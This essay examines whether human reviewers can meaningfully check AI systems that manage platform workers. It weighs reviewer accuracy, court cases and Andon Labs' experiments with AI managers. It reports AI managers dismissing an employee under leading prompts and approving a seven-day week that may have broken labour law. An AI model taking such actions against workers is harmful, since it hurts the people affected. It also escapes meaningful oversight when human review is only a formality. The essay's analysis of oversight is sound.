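Carefully reviewing every decision would take one reviewer for every 14 workers, about as many people as supervising them without the AI. Few employers would pay for that, so if a law required it, reviewers would in practice glance at each decision and click to approve it. Andon Labs similarly expects that people in its own experiments "will not be able to stay in the loop", according to Blooloop. The arithmetic supports this for routine decisions, but reviewing only non-routine ones would take eight reviewers for 10,000 workers. That is a modest cost, and the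 number would not rise if the system started adjusting targets every ten minutes.

Reviewing only serious decisions misses harm that builds up from small ones, such as a month in which Anita gets a third fewer offers. To catch that, a reviewer would have to look at a worker's whole record. Spending an hour a year on each of the 10,000 workers would take about seven reviewers. The closest requirement in current law is the directive's evaluation of the effects of automated decisions every two years, which covers the system as a whole.

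### When the reviewer knows less than the system

In the experiments on human review, people often approved wrong advice even though they had much the same information as the software. A more capable AI manager would have read every message, shift and delivery record, while the reviewer would see a summary, perhaps written by the same system.

Suppose the system blocks 1,000 accounts and is right about 980 of them. A reviewer who reads the same files and judges each case independently is right 90 percent of the time. He lifts 18 of the 20 wrongful blocks, but also 98 of the justified ones. He would make fewer mistakes by upholding every block. If also hearing from each worker raises his accuracy to 99 percent, he lifts nearly all of the wrongful blocks and only about ten of the justified ones.

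The numbers are invented, but they suggest that as systems improve, a reviewer will add little by rereading the file and forming his own opinion. He can add a lot by asking the worker for facts the system lacks and by checking whether the reason for the decision is lawful. Checking the reason does not require him to be cleverer than the software, since even a perfect prediction that a courier will join a strike is not a lawful ground for blocking her.

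*Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* (Fadilpasic, 2026) summarises a Business Insider report that managers repeatedly overrode an AI system's staffing advice. They said it did not understand urgency and pulled people away from areas that needed them. Amazon concluded that the system could not deliver its benefits if managers ignored it. The managers knew their own areas, but each also had an interest in keeping as many staff as possible, and the system may have had good reason to move people because it looked across the whole building. The report gives no results that would settle the argument, so it is hard to tell who knew more. It does show that people will overrule software when they understand the work and answer for the outcome, which is not true of an employee reviewing 200 fraud flags from another city.

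### Contesting the outcome

An outside body can judge an AI manager's results without understanding how it works. The unions in Bologna won their case against Deliveroo without first getting an explanation of its ranking system. If the employer has to prove that it had a good reason for a decision, using a system that nobody can explain weakens the employer's case.

In a similar dispute in the United States, Gao and colleagues report, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, whose AI screening software almost every Fortune 500 company uses, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. The court has not decided whether the software discriminated, but the case can go ahead even if no applicant knows why the software rejected her.

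Compensation also works regardless of how the decision was made. Under a back-pay rule like Washington State's, a company would owe less if its system made fewer mistakes, but it would still owe back pay for mistakes nobody could explain. Of these rights, the combination of a required good reason, an outside decision-maker and back pay looks least likely to weaken as AI improves. This is an inference from how the rule works, because no tribunal has yet applied it to a language model's decision.

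It does require someone the worker can sue. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system recognises an AI agent as a person. If an agent on RentAHuman refused to pay a worker, the worker would need to find the agent's owner, who might be abroad, or sue the website. The directive's preamble excludes websites that only advertise people's services, and RentAHuman could claim to be one. That claim would be weak if the site also handles the payments and ranks the workers. Andon Labs avoided the problem by employing Luna's staff itself.

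Workers can use AI too. A language model could turn the unconnected data files that Uber sent British drivers into a claim within minutes. It could also draft Anita's complaint in Kannada and keep track of her deadlines. There seems to be no study of whether workers who use AI win more often, and a better argument can't replace evidence that only the platform holds. Complaints that are easy to write could also overwhelm the bodies that hear them. If a platform blocks 5,000 accounts a month and the share of workers who complain rises from 1 to 20 percent, its committee gets 1,000 cases a month instead of 50.

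Wikipedia editors successfully resisted an automated decision-maker called ClueBot, a program that removes vandalism from articles and sometimes overruled them. Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder (2026) analysed the public debates about its approval and found that editors' objections led the developers to refine its rules, limit its authority and create formal ways to challenge it. The editors had advantages that couriers lack, because the debate was public and the bot needed approval. A German works council that can refuse consent to monitoring software has a similar power.

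### The rule that only a person may end someone's work

The directive requires a person to decide on any block or termination, however capable the software is. That person can refuse, and a court can question them about their reasons. The rule also limits how quickly a company can remove people. Software could close 5,000 accounts in a second, but eight reviewers spending half an hour on each would need weeks.

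Luna's case shows how hard it can be to tell who made a decision. Andon Labs says that, as far as it knows, this was the first time an AI boss fired a human. But people at the lab reminded Luna of the rules, asked a leading question, did not settle for the milder recommendation and carried out the dismissal. An employer who wanted to get rid of someone could do all this on purpose, or try several models until one agreed, and then present the result as neutral advice. A rule that a person must decide would not prevent this, but a log of the prompts would expose it.

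The opposite problem arises when software makes a decision that a person formally issues. Gilman (2025) reported in Fortune that managers may be asking AI whether to dismiss their staff. A manager who pastes a chatbot's answer into a letter and signs it has satisfied a rule that a person must decide. The directive would still entitle a platform worker to an explanation if the chatbot counts as a system that supports decisions, but the company may not know that the manager used it.

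Regulators could make it easier to detect when human review is only a formality by requiring platforms to test their reviewers. A platform would add a few files with known mistakes to each reviewer's queue and report how many the reviewers caught. One file might pair a clear photo of the right person with a note that the faces do not match. The result would be easier to interpret than an approval rate. But these tests take up reviewers' time, and neither the directive nor Karnataka's act requires them.

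### The case for an AI reviewer

A human reviewer does not always protect workers better than a model does. In a field experiment at 108 large American companies, employers called back applicants with typically white names 1.6 percentage points more often than identical applicants with typically Black names. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later in the study by Gao and colleagues, 9 favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, and the other 4 showed no significant gap. Replacing people with a model could therefore replace one bias with another. However, an employer can measure a model's bias in an afternoon and switch models, while changing the habits of 500 recruiters takes much longer.

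AI review could also be faster. Anwar Abdella, the Seattle driver, waited nearly a year for Uber to restore his account. An AI reviewer could have read the police's conclusion within a minute of his sending it, and it would have had no backlog and no bonus for closing cases. In the example of the 1,000 blocks, if the system became right 999 times in 1,000, a human reviewer who was right 99 percent of the time would correct its one mistake but wrongly lift ten justified blocks. A law requiring the reviewer's approval could then make decisions worse, unless a wrongful block did more than ten times the harm of a mistaken reopening.

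However, an AI reviewer may share the AI manager's mistakes. After the dismissal, Luna found a possible replacement whose application had several warning signs. Andon Labs replayed the case on its seven models, and all 21 runs recommended hiring. When the lab reminded the models what had gone wrong with the previous employee, 18 of the 21 runs advised checking references first. None of the referees could be reached, and 17 runs still recommended hiring after a paid trial shift. The seven models' recommendations were therefore not independent, even though the models came from different companies, and a reviewer built on the same model as the manager is even less independent.

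A lenient AI manager is also not necessarily a good one. Andon Labs reported earlier in its series that the AI managers Luna and Mona approved all 26 requests for leave and gave no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. Luna also approved a seven-day working week that may have broken California law. Andon Labs' co-founder, Lukas Petersson, said that a human boss would have dismissed the employee much sooner, but he also warned that developers are training models to be "more ruthless and follow goals". The leniency of models in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how models will behave in 2028.

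The directive allows a compromise, because its rule on human decisions does not cover reopening an account. A platform could let an AI reviewer lift blocks immediately, at any hour, and pass every block it would uphold to a person who has heard from the worker. Honest couriers would get back to work quickly, and nobody would lose her work without a human decision. The main drawback would be the impostors the AI reviewer let back in by mistake.

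A platform could test whether this would be fairer than human review alone by sending a randomly chosen half of its appeals to the AI reviewer first and the other half straight to staff. An independent panel would then thoroughly examine a sample from both groups, without knowing which group each case came from. The platform would publish how many wrongful blocks were left in place in each group and how long the workers had waited.
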